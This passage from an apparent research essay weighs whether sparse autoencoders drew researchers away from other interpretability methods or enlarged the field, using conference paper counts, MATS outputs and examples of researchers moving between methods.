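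Ferrando and colleagues, whose work is in the broad count, used SAEs to study hallucination. Without SAEs, they might have studied it with probes. Their work counts as redirected effort under the definition, even though only the method would have been different.

### Did SAEs crowd out other methods or enlarge the field?

SAEs may have crowded out other interpretability work because the field had few experienced researchers and mentors. When a few of them chose SAEs, their teams and trainees did too, so people who might have improved circuit analysis trained SAEs instead. New SAE designs were also easy to publish, which gave people a reason to choose them over slower projects.

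The opposite argument is that SAEs diverted little effort from other work. Shared dictionaries gave beginners something useful to do, since a student with one graphics card could use them to write a paper. On this view, many of these beginners would not otherwise have worked on interpretability, and experienced researchers kept working on other things as well.

The two cases predict different things:

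| What to look at | If SAEs crowded out other methods | If SAEs enlarged the field |
|---|---|---|
| Other interpretability work, 2023 to early 2025 | Stalls or shrinks | Keeps growing |
| Authors of early SAE papers | Mostly people who switched | Many newcomers and outsiders |
| People who later leave SAEs | Move to other interpretability methods | Often leave interpretability |
| Other methods after early 2025 | Recover | No sudden change |

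On the first row, the conference data favour growth. Khanbayov and Kurban write that mechanistic interpretability rose with "no analogous topic declining to compensate". The number of papers with the broader label "interpretability" also rose, to a peak 4.4 times its 2022 level, while the conferences grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025 (own calculation). Between 2024 and 2025, the number of papers labelled mechanistic interpretability rose by 73 and the number of SAE works in the survey by only 21, so SAEs can't explain most of the rise even if all those works had the label. Many papers at the 2025 conferences also report work from 2024, when excitement about SAEs peaked.

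This rules out a collapse of other methods, but they might have grown even faster without SAEs. In the MATS lists, for example, all of the growth in interpretability outputs between the winter of 2023–24 and the following summer was in SAE work, which rose from three outputs to eleven while other interpretability work stayed at six.

The evidence on individual researchers, however, suggests that effort was redirected within interpretability. Google DeepMind's team switched to SAEs from other interpretability research and later moved much of its effort back. Conmy and Marks came to SAEs from other interpretability methods, and Sharkey and Braun left SAEs for another method. But all of them were established researchers, and the case for growth is mainly about people who were not yet known in the field.

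Both cases can be right about different groups. Experienced researchers mostly gave up other interpretability work to study SAEs, but enough people may have joined them for the rest of the field to keep growing anyway. Khanbayov and Kurban have released their topic labels for every paper in the conference data, so someone could test this by removing the SAE papers from the 13, 27 and 100 on mechanistic interpretability and checking how quickly the number of remaining papers grew each year.
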